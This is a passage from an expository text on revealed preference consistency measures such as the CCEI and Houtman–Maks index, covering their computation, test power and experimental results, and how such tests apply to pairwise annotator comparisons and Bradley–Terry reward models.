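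Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed the minimum cost index, which is the smallest total cost of removing direct revealed preferences until no cycles remain, divided by total spending. Removing the preference for xₜ over xₛ costs pₜ·(xₜ − xₛ), the money the consumer would have saved by taking the rejected bundle xₛ. In the example, the cheapest solution is to remove the week 2 preference for $2. Total spending is $30, so the index is 2/30, or about 0.067.

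The scores react differently if we add purchases that cause no trouble. Suppose the shopper makes seven more $10 purchases, none of which creates a new cycle:

| Index | Perfect score | Three purchases | Ten purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Varian (average) | 1 | 0.933 | 0.98 |
| Houtman–Maks | 1 | 0.667 | 0.9 |
| Money pump (for the one cycle) | 0 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Minimum cost | 0 | 0.067 | 0.02 |

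The CCEI stays at 0.8 because it depends only on the worst purchase, however many good ones surround it. The Varian, Houtman–Maks and minimum cost indices spread the same mistake over a longer record. The money pump index also stays the same, because it covers only the cycle. But it adds up both contradictory choices, while the CCEI, Varian and minimum cost indices depend only on the $2 choice. If (4.5, 1) had cost only $3 in week 1, the money pump index would have been much worse and those three would not have changed.

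The Varian and minimum cost indices agree here, since 1 − 0.933 is 0.067, but they differ when one purchase contradicts several others. Lowering a single eₜ far enough to remove the comparison that needs the largest reduction also removes that purchase's other close comparisons, so only the largest reduction counts. The minimum cost index instead adds up the cost of every deleted arrow. Dean and Martin designed it to respond to both the number of violations and their severity.

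### How hard the indices are to compute

The CCEI is easy to compute. Varian's *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* describes a search that tests GARP at e = 1, then at 0.5, then at 0.75 if the data pass or 0.25 if they fail. Each test after the first halves the remaining range. The rice and beans purchases fail at 1, pass at 0.5 and 0.75, and fail at 0.875, and the search closes in on 0.8.

Cherchye and colleagues found a way to compute the CCEI exactly. As e falls, the test result can change only when a comparison drops out, so the CCEI must be either 1 or one of the ratios of a rejected bundle's cost to the amount spent. A computer can sort these ratios and run a binary search on them. With 25 purchases there are at most 600 ratios, so about ten GARP tests are enough. The running time grows as n^2.376 log n, where n is the number of purchases.

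The Varian and Houtman–Maks indices are much harder to compute because there are so many combinations of purchases to adjust or discard. Cherchye and colleagues, including Bart Smeulders and Frits Spieksma, proved that computing either index is NP-hard, so an algorithm whose running time grew as a polynomial in n, such as n³, could also be used to solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

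The proof uses one of those problems, finding the largest group of points in a network with no links between them. Each point becomes a purchase of one unit of its own good for $1. At the prices of that purchase, the goods of linked points cost almost nothing, and all other goods cost $2. Two purchases then contradict each other exactly when their points are linked. The largest consistent set of purchases therefore matches the largest group of unlinked points, so any fast method for computing the Houtman–Maks index would also find that group. No polynomial-time algorithm can get even within a fixed percentage of the right answer, unless every problem in the class can be solved in polynomial time.

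Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) showed that the mean and median money pump indices are also hard to compute. They proposed reporting the largest and smallest values over all cycles, which can be computed in polynomial time. Shiozawa (2015), in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*, proved that computing the minimum cost index is NP-hard, because a method for computing it could also be used to find the fewest arrows to delete from a network to remove every loop.

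These results describe how computing time grows in the worst case, and they matter most for large data sets such as supermarket scanner records. For experiments with a few dozen choices per person, standard optimization software can compute the Varian, Houtman–Maks and minimum cost indices in seconds. Even so, Polisson and Quah attribute the CCEI's popularity mainly to how easy it is to calculate. Chen and colleagues used the CCEI as their main score for GPT-3.5 and computed the Houtman–Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices as checks.

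### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) disputes economists' common claim that a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20% of their income. Money is wasted only if the consumer could have had the same thing for less. That thing can't be the utility they were maximizing, because no utility function fits their choices. It could be the bundles themselves, but then the figure is wrong. Our shopper could have saved 10% by buying both bundles at week 2's prices for $18, or 27.5% by buying each week's bundle in the other week.

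Polisson and Quah, who defend the index, give a more careful reading. If the CCEI is 0.8, then under some utility function the shopper could not have saved appreciably more than 20% on any single purchase without losing utility. Under every well-behaved utility function, the shopper could have saved 20%, or an amount arbitrarily close to it, on at least one purchase. The 20% is therefore a limit on the waste in the worst single purchase and does not measure waste in total spending. Echenique recommends that economists adopt this wording, so the two sides agree on what the number means. Polisson and Quah also mention Paweł Dziewulski's psychological interpretation, in which the index reflects a consumer's inability to tell similar bundles apart.

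There is more disagreement about using the CCEI to rank people. Echenique imagines two consumers, Alice and Bob, who each have the same two sets of preferences, spending 10% of their money on the first of two goods under one set and 90% under the other. Over ten periods, Alice uses the second set only in the last one, while Bob switches every period. Alice is clearly more consistent, but both have a CCEI of 0.8 because a single conflict of that size determines the score. The Houtman–Maks index does separate them (0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob), as does the average Varian index (0.96 and 0.90).

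Another of Echenique's examples also applies to the Varian and money pump indices. It has four goods and two shoppers, whose preferences both change between their two purchases. The first shopper divides the money evenly between goods 1 and 2, then evenly between goods 3 and 4. The second buys almost only good 1, then almost only good 3. The second shopper's preferences changed more, as measured by the distance between spending shares, but the second shopper's CCEI is higher, at about 0.5 compared with about 0.42 for the first. This example is less convincing than the one with Alice and Bob, because both shoppers switched to entirely different goods and it isn't obvious that the second one's change was larger.

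Even a well-chosen index measures only the size of a failure, not its cause. In *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016) had people divide money between themselves and someone else on 41 budgets. They worked out which prices would have made each person's inconsistent choices consistent. For most people, the violations tended to disappear if the researchers assumed the person was responding to less extreme prices than the real ones. People with identical scores on the existing indices could differ substantially in these patterns.

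### Perfect scores for inconsistent choices

The CCEI can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives an example, restated here with rice and beans. Rice costs $2 and beans $1, and a shopper spends $12 on 4 units of rice and 4 of beans, written (4, 4), when (2, 5) would have cost $9. The prices then swap, and the shopper spends $12 on (2, 5) when (4, 4) would also have cost $12. The first choice reveals a strict preference for (4, 4), and the second reveals that (2, 5) is at least as good, so the choices violate GARP. But the second comparison is an exact tie in cost, so any e below 1 removes it. The CCEI is therefore 1, and the Varian and minimum cost indices also take their best possible values.

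The Houtman–Maks index is ½ and the money pump index is 3/24 = 0.125, so both detect the violation, but both can jump when the shopper's choices change only slightly. Suppose the shopper had bought one gram less rice the first time and spent the money on two more grams of beans. That bundle would have cost slightly more than $12 at the second set of prices, so the shopper could not have afforded it then, and the contradiction would disappear. The Houtman–Maks index would jump from ½ to 1, and the money pump index would drop from 0.125 to 0. Andrews considers such jumps a drawback of using the money pump index as a training signal for language models.

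Chen, Lanier and Quah proved that no index can both change smoothly with the data and give a perfect score only to choices that satisfy GARP. In the example, the one-gram change could be a tenth of a gram, or a thousandth, and the changed choices would still satisfy GARP. A smooth index must give all of these a perfect score, so it must also give one to the original choices, which they approach but which violate GARP. For the CCEI and the Varian index, this error is small in the sense that whenever they give a perfect score, an arbitrarily small change to the purchased bundles would make the choices consistent.

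An experimenter who controls the prices can avoid the problem. Andrews proved that, with probability one, the CCEI equals 1 exactly when the choices satisfy GARP, provided that:

- the experimenter draws each question's prices independently from a continuous distribution;
- income is fixed, or drawn independently of the prices;
- each choice depends only on the prices and income in that question;
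- the chooser spends the whole budget.

A tie occurs only if the bundle from one question costs exactly the whole budget at another question's prices. With two goods, the price pairs that meet this condition form a line in the plane of possible prices, and a random draw from a continuous distribution lands on a given line with probability zero. With more goods, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the same argument holds. There are finitely many pairs of questions, so with probability one there are no ties.

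Without ties, every comparison in a cycle is strict, so each rejected bundle cost less than the full budget. The largest share of the budget that any of them cost, ρ, is therefore below 1. The cycle remains at every e between ρ and 1, so the CCEI is at most ρ.

Real experiments may not meet these conditions. Prices in whole cents don't come from a continuous distribution, so ties are unlikely but possible. A language model that answers several budget questions in one conversation can see its earlier answers, so its choices may depend on more than the current prices. Echenique reports that James Murphy and Samiran Banerjee found such undetected violations to be less rare than one might think. An experimenter can catch them by running the GARP test alongside the CCEI.

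### Where the 0.95 threshold comes from

Economists often treat a CCEI of 0.95 or more as close enough to consistent. The threshold goes back to a footnote in Varian's *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*. Varian wrote that how small a violation must be to count as small depends on the problem, but suggested that 5%, the "magic number" of significance tests, is probably reasonable. Varian also argued in the paper that statistical significance is the wrong standard for judging whether someone optimizes.

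In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, Varian also used 95% as a critical value, "perhaps for sentimental reasons". The data came from 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on things like cigarettes, candy and admission to dances. Over seven weeks, the experimenters halved and doubled the prices of different groups of goods. Nine patients violated GARP, with CCEIs from 0.81 to 0.99. Five of the nine scored above 0.95, so using that threshold raises the number who pass from 29 to 34. The lowest score came almost entirely from one week's choice.

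A CCEI of 0.95 falls short of 1 by 5% of a budget. This differs from the 5% in significance testing, which is the chance of wrongly rejecting a true hypothesis. We can't tell from the score how often a utility maximizer who makes small errors would score lower, or how often someone choosing at random would score higher.

The same person can also score very differently on different budgets. Echenique gives an example with three goods and a consumer who has two sets of preferences, spending 98% of the money on the second good under one and 98% on the third under the other. The consumer makes one purchase under each. With one pair of price lists, the CCEI is about 0.2. If the first list stays the same and the three prices in the second are reassigned among the goods, the choices satisfy GARP and the CCEI is 1. The consumer is equally inconsistent in both cases, but the inconsistency can't be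 detected with the second pair of budgets.

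## Test power and the scores people get in experiments

Choices can satisfy GARP because the chooser is consistent or because the test was easy to pass. Power is the chance that a test detects a chooser who isn't maximizing anything, such as one who picks at random. It depends on the budgets, so an experimenter can calculate it before anyone makes a choice.

### Simulating random choosers

In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed what is now the usual way to measure a test's power. A computer simulates thousands of choosers who each pick a random point on every budget line, and the power is the share of them who fail GARP.

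Random choices can contradict each other only if the budget lines cross. Suppose rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2 a kilo for two weeks, and a shopper has $10 to spend in the first week and $20 in the second. The budget lines are parallel. In the second week, the shopper could have afforded anything they might have bought in the first, but in the first week they could not have afforded anything on the $20 line. No two purchases can violate GARP, so everyone passes, including someone who chooses at random.

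If the shopper has $10 in both weeks and the prices swap in week 2, as in the earlier rice and beans example, the budget lines cross at 3⅓ kilos of each good. The purchases contradict each other only if the shopper buys less than 3⅓ kilos of rice in week 1, when it is cheap, and more than 3⅓ kilos in week 2, when it is expensive. In week 1, the shopper can buy anything from 0 to 10 kilos of rice, so a random choice falls below 3⅓ a third of the time. In week 2, the most they can buy is 5 kilos, so a random choice falls above 3⅓ a third of the time. Both happen one time in nine, so the test's power is only 11%.

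Adding a third week, in which both goods cost $1, may or may not help:

| Budgets | Random choosers who fail |
|---|---|
| Same prices, with $10 and then $20 | 0% |
| Weeks 1 and 2 | 11% |
| Weeks 1 and 2, plus week 3 with $10 | 11% |
| Weeks 1 and 2, plus week 3 with $6.67 | 33% |

With $10 to spend in week 3, the new line meets the other two only at their ends, where the shopper buys only rice or only beans. With $6.67, it passes through the point where the other two cross, and the chance of a contradiction is one in three whichever point on it the random chooser picks.

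Tests on household purchase records often have little power because, as Harbaugh, Krause and Berry note in *GARP for Kids* (2001), market prices change little and the data usually lump goods into broad categories. Experimenters can choose prices that give their tests much more power. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave each participant 25 randomly drawn budget lines with two goods. When they simulated 25,000 random choosers on budgets of this kind, every one violated GARP.

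The same simulation gives a baseline for judging CCEI scores. The random choosers averaged 0.659, and only about 5% scored above 0.925, so a score of 0.95 on these budgets is hard to get by chance. But on the budgets for weeks 1 and 2 above, 89% of random choosers would score a perfect 1.

Picking uniformly along the line is only one way of not maximizing anything. Some researchers instead have the simulated choosers draw from the choices that real participants made, which usually makes the random benchmark harder to beat. In an online appendix, Choi and colleagues also simulate people who maximize utility but make mistakes. The probability of choosing a bundle x is proportional to

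e^(γU(x))

where U is the utility function and γ measures how sensitive the chooser is to differences in utility. At γ = 0 the choice is random, and as γ grows, costly mistakes become rarer. Comparing real scores with simulated ones at several values of γ gives some idea of how precisely people are choosing, which a fixed threshold of 0.95 can't do.

### Predictive success

In 2011, Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford adapted an idea of Reinhard Selten's to combine the pass rate and the difficulty of the test in one number:

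predictive success = r − a

Here r is the share of people who pass, and a is the share of all possible choices that would pass. If the simulated choosers pick uniformly, a is 1 minus the Bronars power. The result is close to 1 if nearly everyone passes a demanding test, and close to −1 if nearly everyone fails a test that is hard to fail. It is close to 0 if people do about as well as chance.

If 90% of one group pass on the budgets for weeks 1 and 2, their predictive success is only 0.01, because 89% of possible choices pass. If 60% of another group pass a test that only 2% of possible choices pass, their predictive success is 0.58. The second group provides much better evidence for utility maximization despite its lower pass rate.

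Because r ignores the size of violations, some economists instead subtract the average CCEI of random choosers from the observed CCEI.

### Experiments with children and adults

Harbaugh and colleagues tested children from public schools in Eugene, Oregon, and economics undergraduates. Each participant saw 11 lists, each with three to seven bundles of potato chip bags and juice boxes, and circled their favorite bundle on each list. The experimenters then picked one list at random and gave the participant the bundle they had circled, so any choice could determine what they received. Because the goods came in whole units, the researchers counted the chosen bundle as strictly preferred to a bundle B only if the list included a bundle with more of one good than B and no less of the other.

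| Group | People | No violations | Mean CCEI | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders, about 7 years old | 31 | 26% | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Sixth graders, about 11 | 42 | 62% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 65% | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Random choosers | 10,000 simulated | 2% | 0.75 | 0 |

The random choosers in the table picked each bundle as often as the participants did. The last column therefore only approximates Beatty and Crawford's measure, which gives all possible choices equal weight.

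Consistency improved a lot between ages 7 and 11 and hardly at all after that. The youngest children's mean CCEI was nearly as high as the undergraduates', even though far fewer of the children passed the test, because most of their contradictions were small. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26% of second graders can choose rationally, since the percentage who pass depends on how hard the test is.

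They had first tried to use economics faculty and graduate students as the adult benchmark. These participants knew the theory and later admitted that they had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing violations. Most picked bundles at the ends of the lists because they knew this would guarantee a pass, whether or not they wanted that much juice.

Other early experiments produced very different violation rates. Harbaugh and colleagues report that James Andreoni and John Miller had 142 students divide money between themselves and another person on eight budgets, and 9% violated GARP. Reinhard Sippel gave 42 students ten budgets for eight consumer goods, and 24 students (57%) violated it.

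Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv introduced a popular computer version of the task in 2007. Participants see a budget line on a graph and click on a point to divide their money between two accounts. The computer then pays out one of the two accounts, chosen with equal probability. The 93 participants, students and staff at Berkeley, made 50 choices each. Their CCEIs averaged 0.954, and 60 participants scored above 0.95.

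Choi and colleagues later gave the task to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online, and the experimenters paid them for one picked at random. The average score fell to 0.881, even though a shorter test is easier to pass. About 45% scored above 0.95, and 23% had no violations.

Poor choices can still get a perfect score on this task. Someone who always puts everything into the first account gets a CCEI of 1, but often buys the more expensive of two equally good gambles. To detect such choices, the researchers added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay out, swapping them shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about the money. The average CCEI for the original and mirrored choices together was 0.733.

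Passing GARP is even harder with three goods than with two. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) reanalyzed an investment experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the mean CCEI was 0.870.

### Why averages are hard to compare

In the earlier studies that Chen and colleagues collected as a benchmark for GPT-3.5, mean CCEIs ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, with an average of 0.918. Much of this range could come from differences between the tests rather than differences in how consistent the populations are.

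*Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable* (Stango and Zinman, 2020) used the Dutch task with American adults, but cut it from 25 choices to 11 to save survey time. The average shortfall from a perfect CCEI was only 0.05, compared with 0.12 in the Netherlands, because the shorter test was easier, not because the Americans were more consistent. The first 11 choices of the Dutch participants gave nearly the same distribution of scores as the American sample. Fatigue doesn't explain the gap either, since Stango and Zinman found that short blocks of choices scored about the same early and late in the task.

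Nearly equal scores can be misleading too. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 24 months of supermarket records for 1,055 shoppers in southern China, who also made 22 choices in an investment task like the Dutch one. The mean CCEI was 0.946 for purchases of meat and vegetables and 0.941 for the investments.

The researchers then compared each person's CCEI with scores from shuffled versions of that person's choices. They kept the person's budgets, shuffled the shares of spending among those budgets 10,000 times, and calculated the CCEI each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores were higher than the real one, they counted the person as an approximate utility maximizer. In the investment task, 77% of people met this standard, but only 23% did in the supermarket.

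The difference probably overstates how random the shopping was. Someone who spends nearly the same share on meat every month may be quite consistent, but shuffling nearly equal shares changes little, so the real score will be close to the shuffled ones. Still, a CCEI of about 0.94 was good evidence of maximizing utility for most people in one setting and for a minority in the other.

### Consistency and wealth

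Choi and colleagues tested whether people's scores in an artificial task are related to outcomes in their lives. They chose household wealth as the outcome because it results from many decisions over many years. Their main analysis covered 517 households and used the score of the person who managed the money. Among households with similar income, education, family structure and other characteristics, a CCEI one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth. The estimate ranged from 15% to 19% across different versions of the analysis.

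The link held when the researchers controlled for past income and other factors. It was weaker with a version of the Varian index, where the main estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Results with the Houtman–Maks index were closer to those with the CCEI.

Choi and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of a general ability to make decisions, which helps people both in the experiment and in managing money. The data fit that interpretation, but some unmeasured characteristic, such as patience with tedious paperwork, could instead make people both richer and more careful in an online experiment. If consistency is a general ability, the same people should score well again later and on other tasks.

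### Is consistency a lasting trait?

*On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) measured the reliability of consistency scores in eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. The rest comes from variation in each person's own scores. By a common convention, reliability below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and 0.75 or more is good.

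In their largest new experiment, 148 people divided money between themselves and their best friend on 40 budgets, then did it again. They used three versions of the task, which showed the choices as a graph, a slider or a list of bundles. The reliability of the CCEI ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across the versions. Agreement between the versions was lower, at about 0.4, so part of a person's score depended on how the screen displayed the choices.

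About five months later, 97 of the participants returned. Over that period, reliability was 0.51 for the CCEI and 0.53 for the Houtman–Maks index. Both are about as high as when people repeated the task on the same day, so whatever the scores do measure seems to last.

The researchers also reanalyzed well-known experiments, mostly by splitting each person's choices in half and comparing the two scores. The reliability of the CCEI was 0.26 for the 2007 Berkeley experiment and 0.50 for the Dutch one. These figures probably understate the reliability of the full tasks, because each score uses only half the choices. But no dataset reached the "good" range on either index.

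Reliability can be low because the measurements are noisy or because people barely differ. Nitsch and colleagues favor the second explanation. Most participants scored high, leaving little room for differences between them. When the researchers let people revise some of their choices, which should have removed careless mistakes, neither consistency nor reliability improved. Predicting a person's second score from their first was about half as accurate as predicting the average for everyone.

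Stango and Zinman attribute more of the variation to noise. They surveyed 845 American adults in 2014 and again in 2017, measuring 25 biases, including inconsistency with GARP. The correlation between people's rankings in the two years averaged only 0.33. But biases are related to one another, so the researchers could use a person's other biases to filter out some of the noise in each measure. This raised the average correlation to about 0.80. Since that is an average over 25 biases, consistency with GARP could be much more or less stable than the rest.

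The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is noise, an experimenter can collect more choices, at least until people get tired. In Nitsch and colleagues' 148-person experiment, the number who reported being very tired rose from 10 after the first measurement to 29 after the second. If people barely differ, more choices won't help much, and the experimenter needs harder decisions or time pressure to make their differences measurable.

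Scores from different settings are even less closely related. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the 1,055 shoppers' scores in the investment task and in the supermarket, whichever index they used. Supermarket scores from different years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. In a separate experiment with 302 people, correlations between tasks involving investments, sharing money and buying food were higher, at 0.25 to 0.41.

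Noise alone is unlikely to explain the lack of correlation between consistency in the supermarket and consistency in the investment task. Suppose the reliability is 0.5 for the investment task and 0.15 for the supermarket, and the true correlation is 0.5. Noise would shrink the observed correlation to 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.15), or about 0.14, which should be easy to detect in a study of 1,055 people. The true correlation is therefore probably small. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be a set of separate skills, much as psychologists distinguish several kinds of intelligence.

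### Screening individuals and comparing groups

A reliability of around 0.5 makes it risky to judge individuals by their scores. If scores followed a bell curve and the correlation between two tests were 0.5, only about a third of the people in the lowest tenth on the first test would also be in the lowest tenth on the second. Real CCEIs cluster near 1, so the exact share would differ, but screening people with a single test would still reject many who would have done better on a second one.

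Comparisons between groups are much more reliable, because random variation in individual scores tends to cancel out in an average. In the Dutch experiment, the mean CCEI was 0.920 for people under 35 and 0.843 for those aged 65 or over. The gap of 0.077 is almost six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the standard deviation was 0.12 in the younger group and 0.16 in the older one, so many older people scored higher than many younger ones, and age is a poor predictor of any one person's score.

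For the same reason, an experimenter can use the CCEI to find out whether time pressure or a confusing interface makes people less consistent, by randomly assigning people to two conditions and comparing the average scores. Noise then means the experimenter needs more participants, but it doesn't bias the comparison unless one condition also changes the power of the test.

Low reliability also doesn't discredit the link between consistency and wealth, because random errors in a score usually weaken its correlation with other things. The true relationship may be stronger than Choi and colleagues measured. Even a stronger relationship would be an average over hundreds of households, and a single low score would be weak evidence of how well a particular person manages money.

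## What the axioms become when the data are pairwise comparisons

An annotator who compares two answers has no budget and sees no prices. The record shows only which answer they picked and which they rejected. A grocery purchase ranks one bundle above everything else the shopper could afford, but a comparison ranks one answer above only one other. Without prices, an auditor also can't calculate the CCEI, which measures the severity of a contradiction by the money involved.

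### Consistency without prices

With budget data, the assumption that more is better rules out a shopper who likes everything equally and would therefore pass any test. No similar assumption holds for answers, because a longer answer may be worse, so an auditor needs a different assumption to rule out universal indifference.

The usual assumption is that the annotator strictly prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one. Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, gave the corresponding consistency condition for choices from sets of any kind, the congruence axiom. If a chain of choices reveals a preference for A over B, and the chooser picks B from a set that also contains A, the axiom requires them to pick A from that set too. An annotator who may pick only one of two answers can't do that, so they must not pick B over A. Pairwise comparisons are therefore consistent when they contain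 no preference cycles. The shortest possible cycle is giving different verdicts on the same pair on two occasions.

The absence of cycles is also enough to guarantee a ranking. Without cycles, at least one answer never lost a comparison, by the same argument that Fostel and colleagues used to begin their proof. We put that answer at the top, remove it, and repeat with the rest. Numbering the answers from the bottom up then gives a utility function. This result plays the same role as Afriat's theorem, but it is much easier to prove because the utility function doesn't have to fit any prices.

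Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a forced choice doesn't let people express indifference. An annotator who finds three answers equally good must still pick one from each pair. If every choice is treated as strict, those picks may form a cycle even though the annotator's preferences are coherent. GARP allows for ties of this kind, but the test for cycles does not. A "no preference" button would help by letting annotators report ties.

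*A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) describes another approach, which allows indifference but adds comparisons that nobody would dispute. For example, an auditor could show an answer alongside a copy with an arithmetic error inserted. If a chain of choices and undisputed comparisons places one answer at least as high as another, the second must not be indisputably better. Picking the copy with the error violates this condition, so even one choice can fail the test. But someone has to know which answer is better, so the auditor loses the advantage of not needing an answer key.

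### Unconnected pairs can't fail

An annotator's comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each answer and a line between any two answers the annotator compared. A preference cycle requires a closed loop of lines. The usual feedback record contains one question and two answers, like the earlier PRISM example about the president of South Africa, and annotators don't compare answers to different questions. If each question appears only once, no two lines connect, so there can be no cycles.

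An annotator who judges only unconnected pairs therefore passes whatever they choose, even if they flip a coin, always pick the answer on the left, or deliberately pick the worse one. There is always a ranking that puts each chosen answer above its rejected partner. The test has zero power, like a GARP test on parallel budget lines, and more pairs of the same kind would not help. This is the main obstacle to auditing existing datasets with revealed preference tests.

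Sharing some answers between comparisons may not be enough either. If an annotator compares A with B, B with C, and C with D, no set of verdicts can form a cycle. The same is true if they compare one answer with each of ten others. The number of independent loops is

comparisons − answers + connected groups

where a connected group is a set of answers linked by comparisons. With 30,000 separate pairs, this is 30,000 − 60,000 + 30,000 = 0. The same number of comparisons could instead cover every pair among three answers to each of 10,000 questions. That gives 30,000 − 30,000 + 10,000 = 10,000 loops, provided the same person judges all three pairs for a question. How to fit such loops into a real labeling job is a matter of audit design.

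Some developers ask annotators to rank several answers, then split each ranking into pairs. These pairs have answers in common, but they can't form a cycle because they all come from one ranking. This is true even if the annotator ranked the answers at random.

A reward model does link separate questions, because it scores all answers with the same formula. In a simple version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features of the question and answer. Suppose the only feature is length, and an annotator picks the answer that is 50 words longer for one question and the answer that is 50 words shorter for another. No weight on length fits both choices. An auditor could test for such conflicts, but a failure could mean either that the annotator is inconsistent or that the features leave out something that matters, such as one question needing an explanation and the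 other only a date.

### The coefficient of consistence

Psychologists and statisticians were measuring inconsistent comparisons long before reward models existed. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, considered a judge who compares every pair in a list of n items. They counted circular triads, which are groups of three items whose comparisons form a cycle. If d is the number of circular triads, their coefficient of consistence is

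ζ = 1 − d / d_max

where d_max is the largest possible number of circular triads. It equals (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. A perfectly consistent judge scores 1, and a judge with as many circular triads as possible scores 0.

Counting circular triads is enough to detect any cycle when the judge has compared every pair. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Longer cycles can be shortened in the same way. If some pairs are missing, a longer cycle may contain no circular triad.

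Each item's number of wins is enough to count the circular triads without listing them. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triads, so subtracting the sum of these counts over all items from the total number of triads gives the number of circular ones.

Suppose an annotator compares five answers and ranks them A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, except that they pick E over A. A and B have three wins each, C has two, and D and E have one each. They win 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 of the 10 triads, leaving three circular ones. The maximum for five items is (125 − 5)/24 = 5, so ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The score would be different if the exception involved another pair:

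| The one exception to the ranking | Circular triads | ζ |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 1 | 0.8 |
| D over A | 2 | 0.6 |
| E over A | 3 | 0.4 |

Picking B over A gives a different consistent ranking. Each of the other exceptions creates one circular triad for every answer ranked between the two. In an extreme example from Regenwetter and colleagues with 102 items, changing one comparison can produce either one circular triad or 100, depending on which comparison it is. A heavier penalty for placing the worst answer above the best makes some sense if the annotator meant it, but a misclick can affect any pair. The minimum number of verdicts an auditor would have to reverse to restore consistency is 1 for each of the last three rows.

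As a baseline, a judge who flips a coin for each comparison makes a cycle in a quarter of triads on average, because three comparisons have eight possible patterns of verdicts and two of them are cycles.

| Items | Comparisons | Random judges with at least one cycle | Average ζ of random judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 62.5% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 88.3% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 97.8% | 0.375 |
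| 7 | 21 | 99.8% | 0.375 |

With five items, random judges score 0.5 on average, which is higher than the score of the annotator whose only departure from their ranking was picking E over A. About 70% of random judges would score at least as high as that annotator. The power of the test grows quickly with the number of items, but on a list this short, the coefficient can't reliably distinguish an annotator who made one bad slip from one who wasn't reading.

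### Choices as probabilities

People often give different verdicts when they see the same pair again. Nearly everyone would fail a test that counted every change as a contradiction, so psychologists instead consider how often a person chooses each option. Let P(A, B) be the probability that an annotator picks A over B. When P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least one half, the conditions for consistency differ in how large P(A, C) must be.

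Suppose A is chosen over B with probability P(A, B), B is chosen over C with probability P(B, C), and both probabilities are at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least one half too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least as large as the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C). *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also defines a moderate version, in which P(A, C) must exceed the smaller of the two unless all three probabilities are equal.

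The weak condition is the closest to a ban on cycles. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, note that the condition holds exactly when some utility function gives A at least as much utility as B whenever the person picks A over B at least half the time. Picking A 51% of the time counts the same as always picking it.

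The Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, is much more specific. If the answers have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A, B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The odds of picking A over B are therefore e^(r_A − r_B). Since the score gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, the odds multiply. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in each case, so the odds of A beating C must be (7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, a probability of 49/58, or about 84.5%.

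| Condition | P(A, C) if the others are 70% and 70% | P(A, C) if the others are 80% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 70% | More than 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 70% | At least 80% |
| Bradley–Terry | 84.5% | 85.7% |

Suppose an annotator's real probabilities are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C, and 75% for A over C. These satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity, but no set of scores reproduces them. If the annotator judges each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores give about 66%, 66% and 79%. The fitted model understates the annotator's preferences between neighboring answers and overstates their preference for the best answer over the worst. The order is still right, so the error matters less to a developer who only wants to know which answer is best than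 to one who uses the size of the score gap in training.

None of this helps with unconnected pairs, because without loops, Bradley–Terry scores can be chosen one pair at a time to match any set of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The model can be tested against an annotator's choices only when the comparisons form loops or the auditor restricts the scores in some other way, such as by making them depend on length.

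### Is Bradley–Terry stronger than GARP?

Rawat writes that the Bradley–Terry assumption is strictly stronger than GARP because it requires stochastic transitivity and a specific formula for the hidden reward. This claim needs some care, since GARP applies to individual choices from budgets and Bradley–Terry applies to choice probabilities.

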